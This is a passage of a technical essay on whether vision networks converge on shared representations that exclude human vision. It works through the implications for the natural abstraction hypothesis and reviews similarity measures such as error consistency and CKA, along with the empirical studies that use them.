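# What convergence among machines but not with humans implies for the natural abstraction hypothesis

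## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the puzzle from vision

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world has short summaries that many different kinds of mind will learn, and that most everyday human concepts, such as "tree" or "car", are among them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), set it out in 2021 as a claim to test. If it is true, a capable machine should learn concepts that people recognise, even if nobody tried to teach it those concepts.

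Much of the relevant evidence comes from computer vision, where researchers can compare many image-processing networks with one another and with people. The findings seem to conflict. Networks with different designs and training data organise images in similar ways, yet they differ from people in the features they rely on and the mistakes they make. Explaining why this is awkward for the hypothesis requires first defining representations and abstractions.

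### Representations

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units called artificial neurons. When a photograph goes in, each neuron takes on some level of activation and passes it to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer such as "dog". The network's representation of the photograph is the pattern of activation inside it. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes this pattern as a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers usually take the list from a single layer and treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two inputs count as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Brains have representations in the same sense, with nerve cells in place of artificial neurons.

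Researchers compare two networks by their representational geometry, meaning which inputs each network encodes as near to or far from one another. Comparing them neuron by neuron reveals little, because the twelfth neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Given the words "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish", two language models will probably both place "cat" close to "dog" and "jellyfish" far from either, but they may differ in whether they place "dog" closer to "cat" or to "wolf". In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described the method as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

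### Abstractions

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting distant things and drops the rest. His example in the essay *Alignment By Default* is a tree. The positions of the tree's molecules are of no use to someone standing across a field. Each molecule affects the air next to it, and that air affects the air beyond, but at every step the effect mixes with the motion of other molecules that nobody is tracking. The molecule still affects the air across the field, but there is too much noise by then to predict anything from it. Coarser information does get across, such as the tree's presence and rough size, and the concept "tree" bundles up information of that kind.

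In symbols, let X be the full state of the tree and Y the state of something far away. A good abstraction f(X) satisfies P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)), so the summary predicts Y about as well as knowing every molecule would, while f(X) takes far fewer numbers to write down than X. For example, Wentworth notes on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022) that six numbers fix the position and orientation of a water bottle, although it contains something like a mole of particles. "Far away" can mean any separation, in space or otherwise, across which influence has to pass through many intermediate steps. The mathematics of "natural latents" is a later attempt to make this idea of abstraction precise.

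This doesn't explain why a machine would learn the concept. A perfect molecular simulation of a forest would contain all there is to know about trees, but nothing in it would correspond to "tree" in any simple way. Yet some neural networks have a single neuron, or a single direction in their activation space, that responds to trees, even though their training rewarded only prediction. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth explains this by the limited capacity of real systems. They cannot carry molecular detail from one step of a calculation to the next, so they do better by carrying the summary. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, makes the same point with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction of movement, but it doesn't need to follow each hair, and neither does any other creature that wants to predict cats.

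### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in ordinary thought and language. Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions, and hopes that theorems will settle much of the convergence claim.

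One of these could hold while another fails. Erik and colleagues note that a system could track a spinning gear's speed ω and its temperature T, or it could track only some mixture aω + bT, with any values of a and b. Each mixture is a short summary, so if every learner settled on a different one, the world would abstract well but convergence would still fail.

Learners could also converge for reasons that have little to do with the world's summaries. A 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, compares this to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both need to swim fast. That shared shape depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like them. Learners under similar pressures may likewise share abstractions that a differently built learner would never form.

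Human-compatibility can also hold or fail independently of the other claims. People's concepts might summarize distant information very well while other minds use different summaries that work equally well. Or machines might all settle on the same summaries while people use different ones.

The convergence claim covers only "a wide variety" of learners, so people could be an exception. If it covered every learner, human-compatibility would follow, because people are learners too. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth likewise calls the human part "an obvious next guess" from convergence, which is weaker than a deduction.

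The review by Erik and colleagues divides the claims further. One claim is that most systems draw on the same limited stock of abstractions. Another is that most general-purpose systems can learn everything in that stock. Without the second claim, two minds might use parts of the stock that barely overlap, leaving people unable to follow what an advanced AI is thinking about. They add that human concepts are supposed to lie in the common stock, but the stock may also contain many abstractions that people have never used. So an abstraction that machines share and people lack is not by itself a counterexample. It would be much more damaging to the hypothesis if capable machines failed to learn a basic human concept despite having the data for it.

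### Why shared concepts matter for alignment

People care about trees, families and music, and hardly at all about the states of quantum fields, so giving a machine human goals has to involve human concepts. If a network already has those concepts, researchers could hope to find them inside it and tell which ones it is using. They could also use a concept it has already formed to point it at a goal. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the field, mentions a crude existing version of this called activation steering, in which researchers push a network's internal activity in a chosen direction. In the most hopeful case, alignment by default, ordinary training would produce systems that pursue what people value, without any special method. Wentworth put the chance of this at about one in ten. Erik and colleagues observe that even if human values are not natural abstractions,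 a machine would be easier to interpret if it represented many other human concepts in a simple way. If machines do not share human concepts by default, researchers may have to work harder to make them do so.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim that machines converge comes from mainstream machine learning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) conjectures that neural networks with different objectives, data and even types of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. In the paper's analogy, the thing outside is an event in the world, Z, and its shadows are an image, X, and a sentence, Y. A vision network receives only X and a language model only Y, but the hypothesis predicts that they will recover the same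 Z as both improve.

Huh and colleagues formalize the idea of geometry given above. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector to each input, and the similarity of two inputs is the inner product K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. Two networks are aligned to the extent that their versions of K agree. To measure this, they find an item's k nearest neighbours in each network, calculate the fraction that the two sets share, and average over all items. To compare a vision network with a language model, they use captioned pictures, giving the pictures to the vision network and the captions to the language model.

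"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few; larger networks are more likely to reach whatever optimum exists; and training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks. The paper also proves a result, in an idealised world, for learners trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs that do not. Under mild conditions, such a learner's similarity measure for observations a and b equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information, log [P(a, b) / P(a)P(b)], which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every observation is a one-to-one record of the underlying event, this quantity is the same for pictures as for words, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on words arrive at the same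 geometry.

The argument depends on that "one-to-one" assumption, but a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no photograph shows a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that when two signals carry different information, the information they share will limit how far alignment can rise.

Work from 2026 offers evidence on both sides. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trace the mismatch between vision and language to the data themselves and expect it to persist at any scale. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved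 a version of the hypothesis for one family of networks, which learn by predicting one view of a scene from another. Such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, reach the same representation up to a rotation, provided that each training pair really is two observations of one scene. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) reported that more capable language models still align better with vision models when the captions are clean and informative, though two models trained on the same type of data agree far more closely.

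The broad 2024 wording of the Platonic hypothesis looks too strong in light of this. But the dispute is mostly about whether vision models match language models, and the puzzle from vision depends only on vision networks matching one another, which is better supported. The natural abstraction hypothesis also requires less than the Platonic hypothesis does, because two systems can share the concept "dog" without agreeing on which two dogs look most alike.

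### The puzzle

The evidence that vision networks converge with humans is mixed. Huh and colleagues briefly note that networks align substantially with brains, which they attribute to similar tasks and data, but other work stresses the differences. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, point out that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested people and models on distorted pictures and found that one person's mistakes predicted another person's responses better than they predicted any model's. Greater accuracy does not reliably close the gap. Athreya (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested how models group what they see and found that several leading commercial models were much less humanlike than their benchmark scores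 would suggest.

Suppose machines converge with one another but not with people. That would support the convergence claim, because learners that differ in design and data would have arrived at similar representations. It would also weaken the human-compatibility claim, because people look at the same world and represent it differently. This is arguably worse news than if the networks had also differed from one another. Scattered disagreement could be noise from immature systems, which better training might reduce. If the networks agree, better training may only move them further towards representations that people do not share.

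The difference is also hard to explain as human error. Bosch and colleagues discuss the view that good representations are all alike and that whatever a system does not share with the others is its own private mistake, which would mean that people are the ones who are mistaken. But people share much of their way of seeing with each other, and private mistakes would not produce that agreement.

Researchers disagree about whether the pattern exists. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarity structure of many vision networks into components and checked which components recur across networks. Networks with more of the widely shared components predicted human similarity judgments better. If this holds generally, the components that networks share with each other are also the ones they share with people,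 and the departures from human vision are mostly specific to individual networks.

If machines converged with each other but not with humans, would that undermine the whole natural abstraction hypothesis, or only the part about humans? Such a gap could have several causes. Which of them would make it more reasonable to hope that capable systems learn human concepts by default, and which would make it less reasonable?

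## What a machine attractor that excludes human vision would be

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push, the way a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. A machine attractor in vision would be a way of representing images to which differently built and trained networks tend as they improve. It threatens the human-compatibility claim only if human vision lies outside the bowl. Four conditions define that pattern:

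1. Networks that differ in design and training agree with one another.
2. Their agreement persists or grows as they become more capable.
3. Their agreement with people stays below the human ceiling, the level at which people agree with one another.
4. Networks return to the same representation after modest changes to their training.

If agreement among networks faded as they improved, it would only be a quirk of weak networks. The convergence would include humans if networks matched people as well as people match each other. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports some evidence in that direction: vision models that generalise better resemble one another more and also match human brain responses better. Such a trend could still stop short of the level at which people match each other, so that level has to be measured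 too. For example, a network that predicts people's answers 65% of the time is close to the human level if other people manage only 68%.

Networks might agree merely because researchers train most of them on similar photographs by similar methods, so an attractor also requires that networks return to it after a modest change. The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as modest. A new random seed is a small change, a new architecture is a larger one, and new training images may be larger still. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), vision networks trained on similar hard tasks roughly align across architectures, early layers with early layers and late with late. Among language models, the architecture family, the training objective and later fine-tuning make a substantial difference.

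Changing the training images can substantially change how a vision network behaves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared networks trained on different amounts of stylised imagery, in which texture no longer reliably indicates the object. The share of decisions based on shape ranged from about 21% to 81%, and the most shape-reliant network's mistakes agreed with people's about three times as well as the least shape-reliant network's did. If there is a machine attractor that excludes human vision, training on stylised images moves a network at least part of the way out of it.

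Even the details of optimisation can affect whether networks agree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of very simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs closely agreed on distances or neighbours, however large the finite training sample. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Image networks were less sensitive to this choice, and all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images without weight decay still agreed on neighbours.

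### Agreement on mistakes

Two observers who are both 90% accurate might fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Error consistency, written κ, measures how far their failures coincide. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies, and let c_obs be the share of images on which the observers are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be

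c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is the excess over this, as a fraction of the largest excess imaginable:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means the observers' errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

The measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, as when a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a network calls it a truck. Geirhos and colleagues also treat similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient to establish one. They give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which produce the same sorted list by different steps.

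There is a further problem when accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 95. The best possible match occurs when all five of the model's failures are among the person's 20. They then agree on 85 images, the 80 that both get right and the five that both get wrong, so c_obs is at most 0.85. Chance alone gives c_exp = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. The largest possible κ is therefore 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, even though every mistake the model makes is also a human mistake. Two models at 95% face no such limit and can reach 1. The cap tightens as the model improves:

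| Model's accuracy (person at 80%) | c_exp | Largest possible c_obs | Largest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

This is enough to imitate a machine attractor. Suppose people and networks rank 100 images identically by difficulty, and each observer fails only on the hardest ones. People fail on the hardest 20 and networks on the hardest five. Any two networks then have a κ of 1, as do any two people, while a network and a person have a κ of 0.35. As the networks improve, their κ with people falls towards zero and their κ with each other stays at 1, even though people and networks still agree about which images are hard.

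*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) warns of this effect and also gives κ a more intuitive meaning. Suppose one observer copies the other's response with some probability and otherwise answers independently. When the two are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying. When they are not, κ is that probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. The factor disappears if people get exactly half the images right, so the paper recommends such tests for comparing models of different accuracy. These tests make κ easier to interpret but do not remove the cap. Against people at 50% accuracy, a model at 95% cannot exceed a κ of 0.10, because an observer who is nearly always right cannot often copy one who is wrong half the time.

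More generally, they advise aiming for accuracies around 75% and running at least 1,000 trials per observer. In their simulations, even 400 trials left an uncertainty interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier benchmark. When they recalculated that benchmark with proper intervals, the gap remained, but many differences between individual models were too small to resolve.

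An appendix by Athreya appears to contradict all this. Athreya rewrites the formula as κ = 2 Cov(m, p)/(1 − c_exp), where m records whether the model got each image right and p is the fraction of people who did. The covariance is positive when the model tends to succeed on the images that people find easy. Athreya argues that accuracy fixes only the average of m, so accuracy and κ are "free to vary independently".

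This is not true in general. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 varies little when its average is close to 1, which limits its covariance with anything else. In the example above, the covariance cannot exceed 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.04, which gives the same cap of 0.35. The correction does guarantee that independent observers score about zero at any accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, where they write that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

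The cap explains little of Athreya's results, however. People averaged 72% on the silhouettes in that study and the best model 85%. Those accuracies allow a κ of up to about 0.62, above the human ceiling of 0.49. Two models with the same 81% accuracy scored 0.33 and 0.46, a difference that accuracy cannot explain. The cap falls below the human ceiling only for the three least accurate models, all under 45%.

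A mismatch in accuracy can also be part of what researchers want to detect. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as the correct answer. People scored about 78% on average and ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 18%, so κ between them could not exceed about 0.12. The accuracies differ because the network relied on texture, so the low cap reflects a real difference in how people and the network classified the pictures.

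### Agreement on similarity

Other measures compare which things a system treats as alike, so they do not depend on mistakes. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least belongs. The network's choice is the picture left over once the two with the most similar representations are paired. The agreement score is the share of trials on which the person and the network choose the same picture, and random guessing would score about one in three.

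Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use the largest collection of such judgments, with 4.7 million answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. They estimate the human ceiling on trials that 30 people answered by predicting each person's choice from the majority of the others, which succeeds 67.8% of the time. Athreya tests models on the same kind of trial, but the ceiling is 86.3% because the models are predicting the majority's choice, which is steadier than any one person's. A score of 60% would be close to the first ceiling and far from the second, so each score should be compared with the ceiling for its own target.

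The task doesn't measure how much more similar one pair is than another. One system might place "dog" only slightly closer to "wolf" than to "jellyfish" and another might place it much closer to "wolf", but both would pick "jellyfish" as the odd one out.

The nearest-neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues used has the same blind spot. With Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) standing for item i's k nearest neighbours in networks A and B, it is

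overlap = average over i of |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k.

With m items, the overlap expected by chance is k/(m − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures. The measured overlap also depends heavily on m. Among 256 pictures, a dog's ten nearest neighbours may include most of the animals, while among 16,384 they may all be dogs of one breed, so matching them demands much finer agreement. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a test set from 256 to 16,384 items, the median overlap of vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling of the set reduced the overlap by about 14% for pairs of vision networks and about 33% for vision paired with language.

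Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. Researchers put each network's pairwise similarities K in a table and centre it so that its rows and columns average zero. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

CKA = ⟨Kᴬ, Kᴮ⟩ / (‖Kᴬ‖ ‖Kᴮ‖).

CKA equals 1 when the two networks' similarity tables are proportional. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change the score, but stretching it in one direction does. Because CKA summarizes the whole comparison in one number, it can be high when two networks form the same broad groups but arrange the items within them differently.

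### The dispute over chance agreement

Larger networks can score higher on these measures without being any more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, larger networks usually have wider layers, so their vectors have more dimensions, and when the dimensions are many relative to the test items, even unrelated representations have a CKA well above zero. Second, larger networks also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few.

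Their remedy is to find out what chance would produce. They shuffle the items of one network, so that the picture of a harbour might go with the caption for a cat, and recompute the score many times. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the maximum again in every shuffle.

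Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original protocol of Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, CKA rose steeply with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

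In October 2026 Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration can remove a real trend. CKA's chance level differs between layers because it grows with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses. The best match may come from one pair of layers while the threshold τ comes from another pair with an unusually high chance level. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40. The raw score has risen, but the calibrated score has fallen from 0.38 to 0.33. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level, k/(m − 1), is the same for every layer.

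They tested the explanation on four families of language models, measuring the trend as a rank correlation between CKA and model size:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the layer maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, using the preprocessing of Huh and colleagues, the trend kept the same direction in all four families. So the disappearance of the global trend is weak evidence against global convergence. The evidence for it isn't strong either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. A different way of normalising the vectors also reversed the BLOOMZ trend at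 middle depth, for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) questions the contrast between local and global, because neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and measures which items are related, while CKA is global and measures how strongly they are related. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap also grew with capability.

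You et al. then gave shared links less weight when the two models disagreed about their length. Under a moderately strict requirement, local alignment fell to 39% of its original value and global alignment to 35%. Under a stricter one, both fell to about 6%. A stricter test always lowers the score, but the rise with capability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. They infer that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those things are.

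The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links match more often than chance, but no trend with size has been established.

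All of this concerns vision models paired with language models, but width and depth would inflate a comparison between two vision networks in the same way. A rising CKA is therefore poor evidence that a machine attractor strengthens with capability, unless it is corrected for chance at matched layers. Neighbour overlap is safer evidence if the number of test items stays in proportion to k.

### Different geometry, same concepts

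Even when the geometries of two systems really differ, the systems can have the same concepts. Take four objects: a smooth ball, a rough ball, a smooth cube and a rough cube. System A represents each by two numbers, ±3 for shape and ±1 for texture. System B uses ±1 for shape and ±3 for texture. The object most like the smooth ball is the rough ball in A and the smooth cube in B. The two systems share no nearest neighbours, choose a different odd one out in every trio, and have a CKA of only 0.22. But in both systems, the sign of one number gives an object's shape and the sign of the other gives its texture. Both systems therefore have both concepts and differ only in how heavily they weight each one.

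The same thing can happen in a full-sized network. Shi and colleagues note that if a network computes its outputs as Wh, where h is the representation and W the weights of the last layer, then replacing h by Vh and W by WV⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible matrix V. This replacement can change the geometry of the representation considerably. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) cites a case in which trained networks with different architectures solved a task by similar algorithms but with different representational geometry.

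The inference is safer in the other direction. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that the geometry of a representation captures the information available to a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Two systems with the same geometry therefore make the same information available to such a decoder, even if their individual neurons respond to different things.

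Linear prediction of brain recordings is far less sensitive to differences in geometry. Researchers show the same images to a network and to a person in a brain scanner, then fit a matrix of weights that turns the network's activations into the recorded responses. The score measures how well those weights predict responses to images left out of the fitting. Since the weights can stretch, rotate or discard any direction, the score doesn't measure how prominent each feature was in the network. For example, system A would predict system B's responses perfectly if B were a brain.

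That tolerance makes it hard to tell which network is most like a person. Avitan and Golan tested this on human similarity judgments, where researchers use the same kind of fitting. They fitted 20 networks to the odd-one-out data, had one network generate artificial answers, refitted all 20 to those answers, and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted them best. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80% of the time. Linear prediction and error consistency can also give conflicting results. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, led a benchmark based largely on predicting brain activity, but Geirhos and colleagues found that its mistakes resembled those of an ordinary network far more than those of people.

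Some of this tolerance is appropriate for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since two systems can share a concept without giving it the same weight. The theorems on natural latents also concern recovering one system's concepts from another's internal variables. Networks could therefore satisfy all four conditions on a measure such as CKA and still contain every human concept in a form that is easy to decode. But successful decoding is limited evidence, because a network may carry information about shape that plays no part in its decisions.

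## Evidence that machines agree more with one another than with people

Geirhos and colleagues provided the first clear case in 2020, in the study that introduced error consistency. They compared ten people with sixteen standard networks, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They also tested CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "chair". The researchers pooled the networks' 1,000 categories into the same 16.

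Ordinary photographs leave few errors to compare, because people and networks both get about 96% of them right. The main tests therefore used altered pictures: 1,280 cue-conflict images (the shape of one object with the texture of another), 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. On the cue-conflict images, κ came out as follows:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people, on average | 0.331 |
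| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

The two least similar people made more similar mistakes than CORnet-S and the person it matched best. In all three experiments, networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest agreement, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings, even though the two have different architectures, with 121 and 18 layers. That figure is probably slightly too high because it is the best of 120 pairs on only 160 pictures, but agreement was generally high across architectures.

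The cue-conflict numbers are less striking than they look, because the highest κ possible for ResNet-50 and a person was about 0.12, and 0.068 is more than half of that. Silhouettes are a fairer test, because people averaged 75% accuracy on them and networks 54%, which allows a κ of up to about 0.56. More accurate networks matched people better on silhouettes, but not on the line drawings or the cue-conflict images.

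Human lapses, such as blinking or clicking on the wrong icon, cannot explain why people agree with each other so much better than they agree with networks. Lapses should reduce agreement between two people more than agreement between a person and a network, because a network gives the same answer every time. They could explain only why networks agree with one another more than people do.

The study therefore shows agreement across designs. It doesn't show agreement across training data, because all sixteen networks had learned from the same photographs.

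### Larger and more varied training

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) widened the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Some of the networks had learned without labels, and others had been trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). The networks also included vision transformers, a newer design that relates patches of an image to one another, and a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images.

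On sketches, most networks made similar mistakes whatever their design or training method, and people made different ones. But some more capable networks, trained on much more data, fell between the two groups. The clearest cases were CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, and SWSL, trained on 940 million images. The study identified the first networks whose mistakes were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

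On five of the 17 image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a network's accuracy predicted almost perfectly how humanlike its errors were. On the other twelve, which included rotated, noisy and low-contrast images, the gap stayed large and the errors of more accurate networks were no more humanlike.

The cap on κ could produce at least part of this split. People did better than networks on the five sets, so a better network moves closer to human accuracy and its highest possible κ rises. On the other twelve, networks had already overtaken people, so further improvement lowers the highest possible κ. A flat trend on those twelve is therefore weak evidence that better networks had stopped becoming more humanlike.

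More data didn't always make a network's mistakes more like people's. The network Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and easily beat people on accuracy, but its mistakes matched theirs poorly. To find out what made CLIP different, the researchers relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but the network was no more robust. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did very badly on altered pictures. The researchers concluded that neither the architecture nor the training method was enough alone, and that the two interacted.

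When Klein and colleagues recalculated this benchmark with confidence intervals in 2025, the gap between people and networks remained, and a version of CLIP was still the most humanlike network. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Neighbouring models' intervals also overlapped on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to brains and behaviour. On its error-consistency ranking, any of the top ten models could have been second best.

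Klein and colleagues also observed that two people tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a network, so some of the gap was to be expected. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### When greater accuracy stopped helping

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that networks used to become more like primates as they improved, but no longer do. Had the trend continued, the gap might have closed without special effort. Their first evidence comes from Brain-Score's recordings of monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. Networks predicted these recordings better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, at which point the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate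 networks predicted the responses less well.

Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. The networks' predictions again improved and then worsened. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels photographs more accurately than people do, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

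The third comparison used human judgments from ClickMe, an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that they thought identified the object. The researchers mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer and correlated these maps with the human ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

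The trend lines for these results follow the Pareto frontier, which consists of the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Past the best-aligned network, such a line can only slope downwards, because any more accurate network that was also better aligned would become the new peak. The slope is therefore little evidence about the typical network. The position of the peak is more informative. The network that best predicted the monkey neurons was only about 70% accurate, and none of the more accurate networks has predicted them better.

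A further analysis supports at least a plateau. Among networks with accuracy below the turning point, higher accuracy and larger training sets were associated with better prediction of the neurons. Among networks above it, none of size, architecture or training data explained which networks predicted the neurons better.

This study compares networks with primates, not with each other, so it cannot show whether there is a machine attractor. The fall after the peak could occur because networks are converging on one way of seeing that primates lack, or because each is departing from primate vision in its own direction. The neural scores also come from linear prediction, which can miss large differences in how prominently a network represents a feature.

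### Tests on newer models

Networks trained on images from the web have probably seen many blurred and noisy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore devised six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best models now match or beat the best people on most of these distortions. But the models' κ with people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, similar to that of older networks on earlier test images.

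Li and colleagues took this as a sign that models had become better without becoming more human. However, each person saw a different set of pictures, so each picture has only one human answer, and we can't calculate how much people agree with one another. Without that ceiling, a κ of 0.45 between models and people could be well below the maximum or close to it. In the 2020 study, the κ between two people was only 0.33 on cue-conflict images.

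*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, from March 2026, includes a ceiling. It reuses the 2021 human data and sorts 65 distortion conditions by how much each reduced human accuracy. This allows a fairer comparison between, say, slightly blurred and slightly noisy pictures. The sorting also identifies the pictures on which people were only guessing, and the study excludes these from its comparison with models.

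On the remaining pictures, vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, came closest to the human ceiling at both mild and severe distortion but did not reach it. Convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the image, matched people better than vision transformers did when distortion was mild, but worse when it was severe.

The study also compared the wrong answers that people and models gave, which κ does not measure. For several models, when the model and a person both misclassified a mildly distorted picture, they chose the same wrong category nearly as often as two people would. So the same features can mislead both people and machines.

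These results also count against a single attractor shared by all machines. How well models agreed with people on each distortion varied by family, and families differed more when the distortion was severe. If one family matches people on a distortion and another does not, the two families must be making partly different mistakes. The study didn't measure how these differences compare in size with those between machines and people.

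### The models that reached the human ceiling

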